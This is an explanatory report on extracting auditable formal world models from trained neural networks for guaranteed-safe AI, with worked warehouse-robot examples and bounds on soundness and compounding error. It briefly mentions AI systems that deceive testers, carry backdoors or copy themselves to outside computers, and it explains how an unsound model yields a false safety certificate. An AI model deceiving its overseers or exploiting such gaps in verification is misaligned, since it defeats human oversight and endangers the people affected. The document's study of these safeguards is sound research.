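# Extracting Formal World Models from Trained AI Systems for Guaranteed-Safe AI

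## What is a formal world model, and what is it for in guaranteed-safe AI?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that may act only after a checker has shown mathematically that harm is unlikely enough. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. A proof about harm requires a description of the world. The formal world model is a mathematical description, with explicitly stated meaning, of how the world changes in response to the AI system's actions, written in a form that a proof checker can use.

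In most AI safety work today, developers build a system, test it on many examples and look for problems. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, proposed bridge-building as an example to follow in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She said that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas civil engineers can now state how likely a given bridge is to fail under a given load. She and her co-authors want to be able to make similar statements about AI.

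### The three components

The AI system can be of any kind, including a network that nobody understands. The framework places a world model, a safety specification and a verifier around the system.

The world model takes a situation and a proposed action or plan, and outputs the courses of events that could follow. Ammann describes its purpose as predicting what would happen if the system took action A, and what would happen if it took action B. These predictions must include uncertainty. Some outcomes are random with known odds. For others, the modeller can list the possibilities but has no grounds for giving odds (computer scientists call this nondeterminism), so the model has to leave all of them open. The model need not describe everything, and what it can leave out depends on its use. Weather is probably unnecessary in a model for a warehouse robot but necessary in one for a power grid.

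The safety specification classifies each course of events, described in the world model's terms, as acceptable or unacceptable. It also sets a maximum probability for the unacceptable ones. For example, it might cap the chance of a collision or forbid the system to copy itself to outside computers. It can refer only to things the model has variables for, so it cannot protect workers if the model has no variable for them.

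The verifier takes the proposed action, the model and the specification, and either issues a certificate that other people can audit or withholds one. In the best case, the certificate is a formal proof that the action meets the specification. If the verifier does not find such a proof, it may still prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation, such as one in a million per year of operation. A weaker option than either is an estimate that provably converges to the right probability with more data or computing time, but may be off by an unknown amount at any given moment. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a programme document from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, accepts such estimates if the method includes adversarial training, a deliberate search for cases that break it. An earlier version asked for only sound bounds.

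A self-driving car shows how the parts work together. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, imagined a network, trained on driving data, that turns camera images into steering and throttle commands. A separate model, built on Newtonian physics, tracks the surrounding objects and their momentum. The specification rules out collisions and limits how sharply the car may accelerate. Before each command takes effect, the verifier works out its consequences over the next few moments. If they break the specification, the car slows down or pulls over. Ben Goldhaber, the other guest, accepted the sketch but pointed out that a car should sometimes cross a double yellow line, for instance to avoid a person in the road, so even this specification is hard to write. To provide a guarantee, the verifier also has to cover every course of events that the model allows, not just one simulated run.

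### Why the verifier needs a model

Without a world model, people can only prove things about how an AI system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, they might prove that a robot's network sends the brake command for every camera image in a certain set. But whether the robot stops before it reaches a worker depends on its speed, its load and the floor, none of which is part of the network. A specification about injuries has no meaning until a world model connects brake commands with stopping distances.

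Real-world tests do make that connection, one case at a time. Ammann gives two reasons why this falls short for powerful systems. Testing might miss a system's failures, either because the system is deceptive or because it contains a backdoor, a flaw that only a rare trigger sets off. And a powerful system may change the world so much that it meets situations unlike any in the tests. A world model lets the verifier reason at once about all the cases the model describes, including untested ones.

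The guarantee holds only relative to the model, so the certificate may be worthless if the real world departs from it. Ammann replies that black-box testing also rests on assumptions, but unwritten ones, whereas an expert can read an explicit model and point out what it omits. She would also keep monitoring after deployment and pass control to a more conservative backup system when observations start to deviate from the model's predictions. This is a fair answer, but the safety argument still depends almost entirely on the quality of the model.

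### States, actions and transitions

This report uses four terms from decision theory and machine learning. A state is a description of the world at one moment, complete enough that knowing what happened earlier wouldn't help predict what comes next. An action is something the agent can do in a given state. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, given its situation and its goal.

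*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) uses the example of a warehouse robot that delivers packages and must not hit workers or other robots. A simplified version, with invented numbers, fits into four rows.

| State | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| At the dock | Take the corridor | In the corridor, 1 |
| At the dock | Take the shortcut | In the shortcut, 1 |
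| In the corridor | Drive on | Delivered, 0.999; collided, 0.001 |
| In the shortcut | Drive on | Delivered, 0.98; collided, 0.02 |

Suppose the specification allows a collision probability of at most 0.005 per delivery. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability q collides with probability 0.001(1 − q) + 0.02q = 0.001 + 0.019q. The verifier can therefore prove that the policy meets the specification exactly when q is at most 4/19, or about 0.21. For example, a robot that takes the shortcut a tenth of the time meets the specification, but one that always takes it does not.

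Delgrange's robot, however, trained in the main corridor and rarely visited the shortcut. It never observed the forklifts that drive there, so its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe. If 0.0001 replaces 0.02 in the last row (and 0.9999 replaces 0.98), every policy passes, and the proof contains no mistake. The proof applies to the real warehouse only if the model allows for everything that can happen there, a property called soundness.

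A real robot also has to infer the state from camera images and a record of its past actions. Much of the confusion over the phrase "world model" comes from this difference between state and observation.

### Three things that people call a world model

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) contrasts vision researchers, who may judge a world model by how faithful its images look, with reinforcement-learning researchers, who judge it by whether it improves an agent's performance. Both can report strong progress, but their results may not be comparable.

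Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often use "world model" to mean a representation of the world's current state. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say a network has learned one when a simple function, such as a linear one, can read a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activations, and no equally simple function can read that state directly from the input. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents its position on a floor plan of the living room. They deliberately leave the effects of actions out of the definition. A verifier could use such a representation to find the vacuum cleaner's current position, but not to predict its position after a left turn.

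Their criteria can conflict with a verifier's needs. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. The table would meet a verifier's needs, though, because it is explicit, everyone knows what its entries mean, and it covers every case.

People who build video generators and robots usually use "world model" to mean a predictor of the next observation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the version that takes actions into account as p(o′ | h, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the agent's history h of observations and actions and its current action a. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the observations that actually followed. Google DeepMind's Genie 3,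 which generates an environment frame by frame in response to a user's commands, is a model of this kind. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, warns that the output of such models can look convincing and still be physically wrong, with errors about hidden objects or contact between bodies that accumulate over a long run.

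A more basic difficulty for a verifier is that even a flawless video of the next minute has no variable for "worker" or "collision", so something else has to find them in the pixels. The verifier can also do little more with a network of this size than run it many times and count the accidents, which is still testing, but in a simulator.

Many systems predict a compressed internal code z instead of images. This looks closer to a transition function, since it has the form p(z′ | z, a), but z is whatever training produced, and Zhu cautions against confusing it with the state. In the extreme case, the encoder maps every history to the same constant, so the network predicts the next code perfectly even though the code contains no information about the world. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) makes the general point that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe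 to rely on.

The verifier needs an explicit transition law whose states have a stated meaning, like the warehouse table. Delgrange asks for models that are formally analysable as well as predictive. Such a model can be written in PRISM, a language for describing systems with random behaviour. A tool such as Storm can then compute the probability of reaching a bad state. Classical methods for deriving a policy that provably meets a specification need an explicit, finite model. In the open-ended settings where learning does well, such a model has too many states for these methods to explore them all in practice.

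### The scale from Level 0 to Level 5

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues rank the ways of supplying a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A trained generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed |
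| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with machine learning, which human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | No particular model; the guarantee has to hold in all possible worlds |

A probabilistic causal model is a set of named variables and a rule for each that gives its probabilities in terms of its direct causes. Because the rules describe causes, not just correlations, one can set a variable, as an action would, and calculate the effects. The warehouse table would reach Level 3 once people who know the warehouse had checked every row, a check meant to catch the forklift problem. Genie 3 would be at Level 1 if somebody used it as the world model for a safety check.

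The ranking does not measure accuracy, and a Level 1 simulator may predict far better than any model that a committee of experts could audit. A model also needs more than named variables to reach Level 3. GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, predicts hundreds of atmospheric variables, each of which a meteorologist can name. But GraphCast belongs nearer to Level 1 because it computes tomorrow's values from today's with a large network that nobody can audit line by line.

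Extraction means trying to get from Level 1 to Level 3 by starting with a network that already predicts the world well and querying its behaviour or reading its internals to obtain a model that experts can audit and a verifier can use. The framework does not require extraction. The verifier's model can be entirely separate from any model inside the AI system, and Ammann and Goldhaber expect people to build it with the help of generative AI, since in most domains of interest the work is too large to do by hand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both kinds of work: distilling learned algorithms into code, and developing verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment. It also states that current methods cannot yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems.

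Extraction is attractive because trained networks may already contain the knowledge a formal world model needs. Companies have spent enormous sums training networks to predict text, video and the results of actions, and writing out the same knowledge by hand would be wasteful. But training rewards prediction, and a network can predict well without storing its knowledge as named variables and readable rules. Can people turn what a trained network has learned into a formal world model, or do they have to write the model themselves?

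## Where do the main proposals expect the world model to come from?

Some people who want guaranteed-safe AI expect AI systems to help people write the world model in a readable formal language from the start, and others hope to extract it from a trained network. Few plan to write the whole model by hand.

### A model that people and AI grow together

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple (davidad), first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed separating work that a single network often does at once. One part of the system learns a world model from scientific data and finds out what the people affected want. Another part plans against that model, and a third acts in real time. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans its moves with a learned model and that he thought could probably beat GPT-4 at Go. So separating the parts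 need not reduce performance. But as he concedes, MuZero's model wasn't trained to be interpretable, so the example does not show that people could understand such a model.

In his plan, AI services called modellers produce the readable model. They take real-world data and ideas from human scientists, propose purely descriptive models, and use these to extend a shared formal vocabulary step by step. People review the proposals much as programmers review each other's code, and a version-control system records who has approved each part and where reviewers disagree. Some modellers look for courses of events that the formal model allows but that people would find very surprising. This would catch a model in which parcels pass through walls. It would work less well for the forklifts missing from the warehouse robot's model, because people would not find an uneventful delivery surprising.

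Where a single probability distribution would be unjustifiably precise, the plan uses a credal set, a convex set of distributions. In the warehouse, the model might give only a range for the shortcut's collision probability, from 0.0001 to 0.03. The verifier must then assume the worst value, 0.03, so the robot may take the shortcut at most 4/29 of the time, or about 14%.

A commenter under the post summarized the plan using the task of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical cell by cell. People make a "herculean effort" to build a model with several levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, and interpret it as a large set of possible worlds. A policy passes only if, in every one of these worlds, it very probably completes the task with no other large-scale effect. The hope is that any harmful plan is harmful in at least one of the worlds, while some useful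 policy passes in all of them. The commenter thought that much of the difficulty lay in finding such a set and that a toy example should be possible. Davidad agreed and said it was on his list.

The plan rests on four hypotheses:

- The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is about the world model. It holds that people can train a purely predictive model that covers enough of the world, accurately enough, to end the period of acute risk from AI, and that a group of humans can understand all of it as well as scientists understand existing science.
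- The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that people can find understandable features of the model's courses of events such that keeping them all near zero makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely.
- The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis holds that a formally verified checker can put reliable bounds on a policy's performance in the model. AI would only speed the checker up, so a bad AI could waste its time but not corrupt its answers.
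- The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis holds that developers can limit an agent's task to a fixed period, perhaps some decades, so that it does not lock in the future beyond that.

Davidad expected that if any of these proved false, people would notice before deployment, and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. This seems optimistic for the world model, because every reviewer may think a model is complete when it still lacks an important variable.

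He called Scientific Sufficiency speculative, but much more plausible than extracting what an end-to-end policy has learned ("eliciting latent knowledge"). Such a policy is a network trained directly to choose actions, so his comparison doesn't cover networks trained only to predict. He also thought the two approaches shared some research problems, such as finding where a machine's concepts differ from human ones.

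### Keeping the world model and discarding the rest

The case for extraction starts from a thought experiment. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, imagines that researchers can read and edit everything in a highly capable AI's world model, but nothing in its plans or values. Ruthenis argues that this would be enough to make AI safe, and describes three routes:

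1. Developers fine-tune the AI to aim at something they have located in its world model, such as human values or obedience.
2. They discard everything except the interpreted world model and train a new policy on it. The new policy inherits none of the old network's goals.
3. They write a planner by hand that searches over the interpreted model. This assumes that search itself is fairly simple and that most of the difficulty lies in the knowledge.

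Routes 2 and 3 come close to the guaranteed-safe design because they leave a readable model and a separate decision-maker. One drawback is that the model stops growing when researchers extract it, though Ruthenis expects people could program a way to improve it.

Ruthenis's first reason for expecting a network to contain a readable world model is the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the efficient ways of summarising the world depend mostly on the world and not on who is summarising it. The concept of a tree, for example, keeps what stays constant across many trees and drops the rest, so a network that has to predict forests should arrive at much the same concept as people did. If so, the named variables that a verifier needs are already in the network, and researchers only have to find them.

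The other argument is that when two complex systems work together, they tend to develop a stable format for exchanging information. An AI's planner and its many learned heuristics all have to look things up in the world model, so the world model's concepts should share a common format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole model at once instead of decoding it feature by feature. Ruthenis sees no similar pressure on the internals of the heuristics, which may be completely ad hoc, and so chooses to interpret the world model.

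The evidence from real networks was mixed, as Ruthenis admitted. ROME, a technique for editing facts in language models, can make a model talk about the Eiffel Tower as if it stood in Rome. But when asked about Rome, the edited model doesn't mention the tower. Edits to facts about cheese don't carry over to particular kinds of cheese either. One would expect the edits to carry over in both cases if the network kept its knowledge in one place.

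Ruthenis suspected that researchers had not yet found the unified model, or that networks develop one only when they become more capable. An AI that plays chess and argues with people as unrelated tasks can model them separately. If it argues with its opponent during a game, it benefits from connecting the two, because a heated argument may distract the opponent. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because failing to find a unified model in a weaker network would not count against the theory.

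A more serious difficulty for verification is that researchers may be able to read only part of the world model. Ruthenis divides a world model into a store of concepts and an engine that runs simulations with them, and says that most of the arguments for readability apply to the store. The engine may also draw on learned habits that work in opaque ways. Because the engine does most of the prediction of what follows an action, researchers who could read only the store would have well-defined variables, and perhaps some of the rules that connect them, but not a full transition function.

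Readers raised further objections in the post's comments. One argued that even a strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural abstraction, that the AI learns faithfully and that people can understand. This reader thought trees and dogs would probably qualify. Another pointed out that, depending on its training, a network may hold several overlapping versions of one concept and lack other concepts entirely. Researchers who want to find particular concepts would then have to influence how the network learns.

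Davidad also commented, in January 2023. (Some copies of the discussion omit his name, but *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* identifies the comment as his.) He considered route 1 much more hopeless than the others and said that routes 2 and 3 covered his own plan fairly well. But he would build AI modules, possibly just by fine-tuning, specifically to help people construct an interpretable world model, rather than extract one from a finished AI. He would then discard the modules and create a new policy that learns only from simulations in that model and has no direct access to data.

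Both plans therefore end by building a new policy on a readable world model. Ruthenis's plan requires researchers to decode the knowledge from a network's internals, while davidad's requires AI modules to first write it in a formal language, where people can reject individual parts.

### Replacing the network with provable code

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, would extract algorithms from neural networks as well as a world model. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they want powerful deployed AI to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Neural networks would discover the knowledge and algorithms but would generally not be part of the final product.

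Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish between learning a computation and running it. Networks learn well because small changes to their parameters change their output smoothly, so training can improve them step by step. A search through Python programs can't work this way, because a small change to a program can change its output abruptly. But a trained network is only one way of carrying out the computation it has learned, and they expect a verified program that does the same thing to perform equally well, perhaps more efficiently. This is plausible if the network's skill comes from an algorithm short enough to write down, but less clear if the skill consists of millions of facts and exceptions, since the program might then have to be as long as the network.

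Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to get the program. A language model could write it directly, much as physicists, whose brains are also black boxes, have written down how objects fall. But since humans are the only species that does this well, they worry that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. The alternative is to give a second AI full access to the trained network to work out what it computes. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal representations and computations. To measure progress, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a collection of networks trained on known algorithms. For example, researchers might train a network to sort lists, then test whether a tool can recover the sorting algorithm the network learned.

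Proving that a drone injures nobody, for example, would require a world model as well as the extracted program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to base this model on physics, with formal models of hardware that include error bounds and a formal version of the hierarchy of approximations that physicists use.

Both men are also co-authors of the 2024 position paper, which treats the two problems separately. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, discuss distilling networks into code as a way to make the AI system easier to verify. They do not include it among their ways of obtaining a world model, of which they describe four:

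- Engineers write the model by hand, as they have done for aircraft controllers and epidemics. This may be impossible for very complex systems such as the world economy.
- Language models write it as a probabilistic program. People may be able to read the result by default, but the authors expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges.
- A learning algorithm infers a probability distribution over many candidate theories from data, an approach that Bengio pursues under the name Scientist AI.
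- Researchers derive the model from the laws of physics, as Level 4 requires, at immense computational cost.

Inferring theories from data is the approach closest to extraction, because a neural network may do the inferring. But the theories can be explicit causal models, which people can read without examining the network's internals.

When the paper's announcement appeared online, a sceptic described the plan as manually building an interpretable model as smart as the AI. A defender replied that people need not build the model by hand, and that it can predict less well than the AI as long as it predicts the variables that matter for the specification, over the range of outputs the AI may produce. The sceptic objected that almost anything in the world can affect those variables, so predicting them might be as hard as predicting everything. The defender answered that cryptographers, for example,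 can already prove a protocol unbreakable, given some assumptions, without a complete model of the people who use it.

This answer works for narrow specifications, such as a ban on communicating outside a trusted channel. The defender conceded that some complex safety properties would probably need a very smart model, and was not optimistic about training a black box on raw sensory data and then extracting variables from it.

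### Safeguarded AI, from 2024 to 2026

ARIA has put £59 million into a version of the plan by David "davidad" Dalrymple. As director of its Safeguarded AI programme, he published a first thesis in February 2024, and a month later he noted that it had made his 2022 post largely outdated. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he insists that teams of humans audit the world models, because every certificate depends on those models.

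Dalrymple also addresses an objection to writing models down, which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton raised in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that the world is endlessly complex, and that people should build in only the methods by which a machine can find and capture that complexity. Dalrymple agrees, so he does not want to fix a list of the kinds of things that exist. The programme would provide a general language for models, and AI "copilots" at or near human level would help write models in it under expert supervision.

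A separate machine-learning strand was to fine-tune AI systems to collect data from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, extract mathematical models from scientific papers, and conjecture models from data alone. One example Dalrymple cites for the last task uses deep learning to discover readable differential equations, which is close to extraction on a small scale. But he did not ask anyone to recover a world model from the internals of a large pretrained network.

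ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals issued that April, offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to run the strand. Under its plan, AI systems at or below human level would help experts write the world model and the specification. A much more advanced system, too unsafe to deploy directly, would work inside a secure box and produce solutions with proofs. The least trusted AI would therefore have no part in writing the model that its proofs refer to. This separation is an argument against extracting the model from that AI, even if extraction were easy, because its errors or deceptions could end up in the standard by which people judge it.

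ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple said frontier models had exceeded his expectations throughout the previous year. He now expected many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop to arrive soon "by default". He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA stopped the selection and decided to expand the toolkit for writing models and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

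By May 2026 Ammann was the programme's director. In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she confirms that the £18 million went to the toolkit. She also gives a political reason for the new direction: timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind such safeguards had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

In the new plan, AI agents and human experts develop the models together. Because the agents will produce far more than people can read, Ammann wants people to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions that the proofs depend on, using tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She writes that how much work people can hand over still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are.

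Cybersecurity comes first because Ammann considers it urgent, as AI is getting better at attacking computer systems, and because there is a precedent for using formal verification there. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. One of these components was seL4, the core of an operating system.

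Cybersecurity also makes the world model easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates software between programming languages. The world model for this task consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. Experts can write both without extracting anything from a network. Energy systems, epidemics and the climate, where a network's learned knowledge might help more, come later in Ammann's plan.

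ARIA's change of course is therefore only weak evidence about whether extraction can work. The agency cancelled work on fine-tuning because general-purpose AI was improving so fast, not because it had tried and failed to extract a world model from a trained network. The same progress might also help the automated interpretability that Tegmark and Omohundro hope for. The change does show that a well-funded programme, due to finish at the end of 2027, expects AI agents and experts to write its models. The better the agents become at this, the more extraction has to offer something they can't, such as knowledge that a network has learned from data and nobody has written down.

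## What must an extracted model satisfy before a safety proof can rest on it?

Knowledge that a network has learned from data helps a verifier only if it comes in a form that supports a proof. The verifier's job sets six requirements, which apply just as much to a model that people write by hand:

1. Every state has a stated real-world meaning, so that the safety specification has something to refer to.
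2. The model gives answers for actions that the source system would never take, because another policy may take them.
3. Every transition that matters to the specification has a bound on its error, and this includes the rare ones.
4. Where knowledge runs out, the model allows too much and not too little.
5. The model is small enough for the verifier to handle.
6. People can audit it.

A network can predict extremely well and still fail all six.

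### Meaning and coverage

*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) counts the unexplained internal representations of learned world models among the obstacles to safety verification. Anyone who labels a pattern in these representations must also define the label precisely. The label "near a worker", for example, needs a definition that settles whether 1.9 metres is near, because the proof will treat every real situation under that label alike.

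The specification needs the same care. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal while staying at least 5 units from an obstacle. The model divides the vehicle's possible positions and headings into cells, and a cell counts as far enough away only if every point in it is at least 5 units from the obstacle.

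The second requirement is a particular problem for extraction, as the warehouse robot's false picture of the shortcut illustrates. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) makes the general point that a model can reproduce the sequences of events one policy generates and still be wrong about states that policy rarely or never visits. A network trained to act well may have learned only that the shortcut is a bad idea. That is enough for the network, but a verifier judging a different policy also needs to know what happens if the robot takes the shortcut.

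### Average accuracy and soundness

Training usually minimises a predictor's average error over its data. A safety proof needs soundness, which a model can lack even when its average error is tiny. Suppose a robot crosses a busy aisle and collides with someone in 2 of every 10,000 crossings. A model that always predicts a safe crossing is right 99.98% of the time but is useless for a proof about collisions.

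The problem gets worse when somebody searches for a good policy inside the model. The search favours whatever scores well there, including options that score well only because the model is wrong about them. As Dann and colleagues put it, a model can be 99% accurate on average and fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit again and again. They would therefore judge a simulator by its worst case over policies,

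max over π of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |,

where V_π(M) is the value that policy π achieves in the real world M, and V_π(M̂) is its value in the simulator M̂. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, training towards this goal cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most to the policies. That helps, but a smaller error is not yet a proved limit on the error.

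Accuracy isn't strictly necessary either. The paper's example is a room with a television showing static. A model that ignores the static predicts the room's appearance badly, but it gives every policy the right value because the static doesn't affect reward.

More data narrows the gap slowly. An event with probability p stays unseen in y independent tries with probability (1 − p)^y, a term that appears in the error analysis of *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026). If a collision happens in about 1 in 5,000 aisle crossings, a record of 1,000 crossings has about an 82% chance of containing no collisions, and a model built from such a record will probably leave them out.

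Peper and colleagues bound the total probability of all the transitions missing from the data by counting those that appeared exactly once, since many one-off transitions suggest that many more remain unseen. For their simulated vehicle, which has only three state variables, they needed about 19 million samples to show with 99% confidence that the unseen transitions had a combined probability below 1%. That bound is still fifty times the collision probability in the aisle. Sampling also cannot distinguish an impossible transition from a rare one. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that a common family of sample-based guarantees leaves room for rare but critical violations. It suggests adding a known limit on how sharply a system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states, which works for braking distances but not for a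 forklift that nobody has recorded.

### The definition of a sound abstraction

Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness by comparing two ways to describe what can follow a real state. The first is to let the world take a step and then translate the result into the model's terms. The second is to translate the current state and then let the model take a step. The model is a sound abstraction if the second method allows every description that the first can produce.

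In symbols, let X be the set of real states and A the set of the model's states. The real dynamics f: X → ΔX assign to each real state a probability distribution over next states. The abstraction relation a: X → 𝒫(A) links each real state to one or more of the model's states, and g: A → ΔA is the model's dynamics. The condition is

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

which here reads from left to right: a real step followed by translation stays within translation followed by a model step. For a system that chooses actions, this has to hold for every action.

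The model state "in the corridor" from the warehouse table covers both a robot with new brakes and an empty tray and one with worn brakes and a full load. If the real collision probability ranges from 0.0004 for the first to 0.0015 for the second, the table's single value of 0.001 is wrong for nearly every real robot, even if it is the correct average. The builder can split the state in two or let the model allow the whole range. Dalrymple and colleagues permit the second option in their formal definition of a world model, where the model may return a set of probability distributions for each state and action instead of just one.

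Peper and colleagues show how over-approximation works when the dynamics are known and deterministic. For each cell, their simplest method computes a box that encloses every place the vehicle could be one step later, then lists every cell the box touches as a possible next state. The box is usually bigger than the region the vehicle can reach, so the list includes some impossible moves. These moves never hide a real accident, but over many steps they combine into accidents that cannot happen, and the verifier then rejects safe behaviour.

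Over-approximation can leave many safe starting states unverified. With 60 intervals for each of the three variables, or 216,000 cells, the method verified only about 22% of the starting cells from which the vehicle actually reaches its goal safely. Using a tighter shape than a box did no better than 22%, and building the model took 162 seconds instead of 9. A model built from samples reached 27%, but it may lack real transitions. On a simple linear system, all three methods verified 93% or 94%. Over-approximation therefore loses little when the dynamics are simple, but extraction would be most valuable in domains where they are not.

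### Errors over many steps

A small error per step can become a large one over a long task. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model. Then people should believe that it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% after 100 steps, but only about 37% after 1,000. To keep it at 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000.

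These figures are guaranteed minimums, and the true values may be higher because many modelling errors do no harm. Without more information about the errors, the guarantees can be improved only slightly. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) compare how the distribution over states evolves in the real world and in the model under the same policy. If the model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability at each step, each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of the remaining overlap, which leads to the same formula. An older argument adds the errors up, and with ε = 0.001 it guarantees nothing after 1,000 steps. Lobel and Parr also construct a two-state example in which the error in a policy's value equals their upper bound, so no tighter bound can hold in general.

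The ε in these formulas measures misplaced probability, which differs from a network's training loss. If a robot may pass a pillar on the left or the right, a network trained to minimise squared error may predict a position in between, inside the pillar. That prediction minimises squared error but puts all the probability on something that cannot happen. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that this kind of mismatch may explain much of learned models' bad reputation for compounding errors. In theory, error that grows in proportion to the number of steps is generally the best one can hope for from single-step data.

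Dalrymple and colleagues propose limiting the time horizon by having operators deploy the system for a fixed period, after which it moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. New observations at the start of each period correct any drift in the model's estimates of where things are, but they don't correct a wrong collision probability, so that error enters the risk calculation again at every crossing.

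### One hundred crossings

Suppose the robot crosses the aisle 100 times, and each crossing has an independent true collision probability of 0.0002. The specification allows a 5% chance of any collision across all 100 crossings. The true risk is 1 − 0.9998^100, or about 2.0%, so the robot meets the specification. Whether anyone can prove this depends on what the extraction produces.

| What the verifier receives | Worst collision probability per crossing | Worst risk over 100 crossings | Result |
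|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002, with a proved error of at most 0.0001 | 0.0003 | about 3.0% | Proof succeeds |
| 0.0002, with a proved error of at most 0.001 | 0.0012 | about 11.3% | No proof |
| A model with no collision transition and no error bound | 0 | 0% | A "proof" of zero risk |

In the second row, the extracted value is exactly right, but the verifier can't rely on that and has to reject a safe robot. This wastes a useful robot but injures nobody. The third row is the dangerous one, because the certificate looks better than a valid one would. The robot in this row deserves approval, but the verifier would just as readily approve one with a collision probability of 0.01, which has a 63% chance of hitting someone over 100 crossings.

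The model in the third row is off by only 0.0002, far less than the error the second row allows for, but it has no proven bound on its error. If the people who extracted it could prove they had overlooked at most 0.0003 of the probability at each crossing, the verifier could count all of that as collisions, arrive at 3.0%, and issue a valid certificate.

The specification also determines how good the extraction has to be. A total risk of 5% allows a collision probability of about 0.0005 per crossing over 100 crossings, or about 0.000005 over 10,000. Testing alone would need roughly 5,800 crossings without a collision to show with 95% confidence that a robot meets the 100-crossing limit, and even this robot would have only about a 31% chance of completing that many without one. The result would also hold only for the test conditions.

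### Intervals and credal sets

A Markov decision process is a model with states, actions and a transition function. An interval Markov decision process gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. The true probabilities can be anywhere within these bounds, as long as they add up to 1 for each state and action.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the verifier's task as a game. The agent chooses actions, and an imaginary opponent, "nature", chooses the probabilities within the limits that hurt the agent most. For a fixed policy that takes action a in state s, let V_k(s) be the highest possible probability of a collision within k steps. It is always 1 in the state "collided". Before any step, it is 0 everywhere else. From there the checker works outwards one step at a time:

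V_{k+1}(s) = max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V_k(s′),

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions that the limits allow, and the sum runs over all next states s′.

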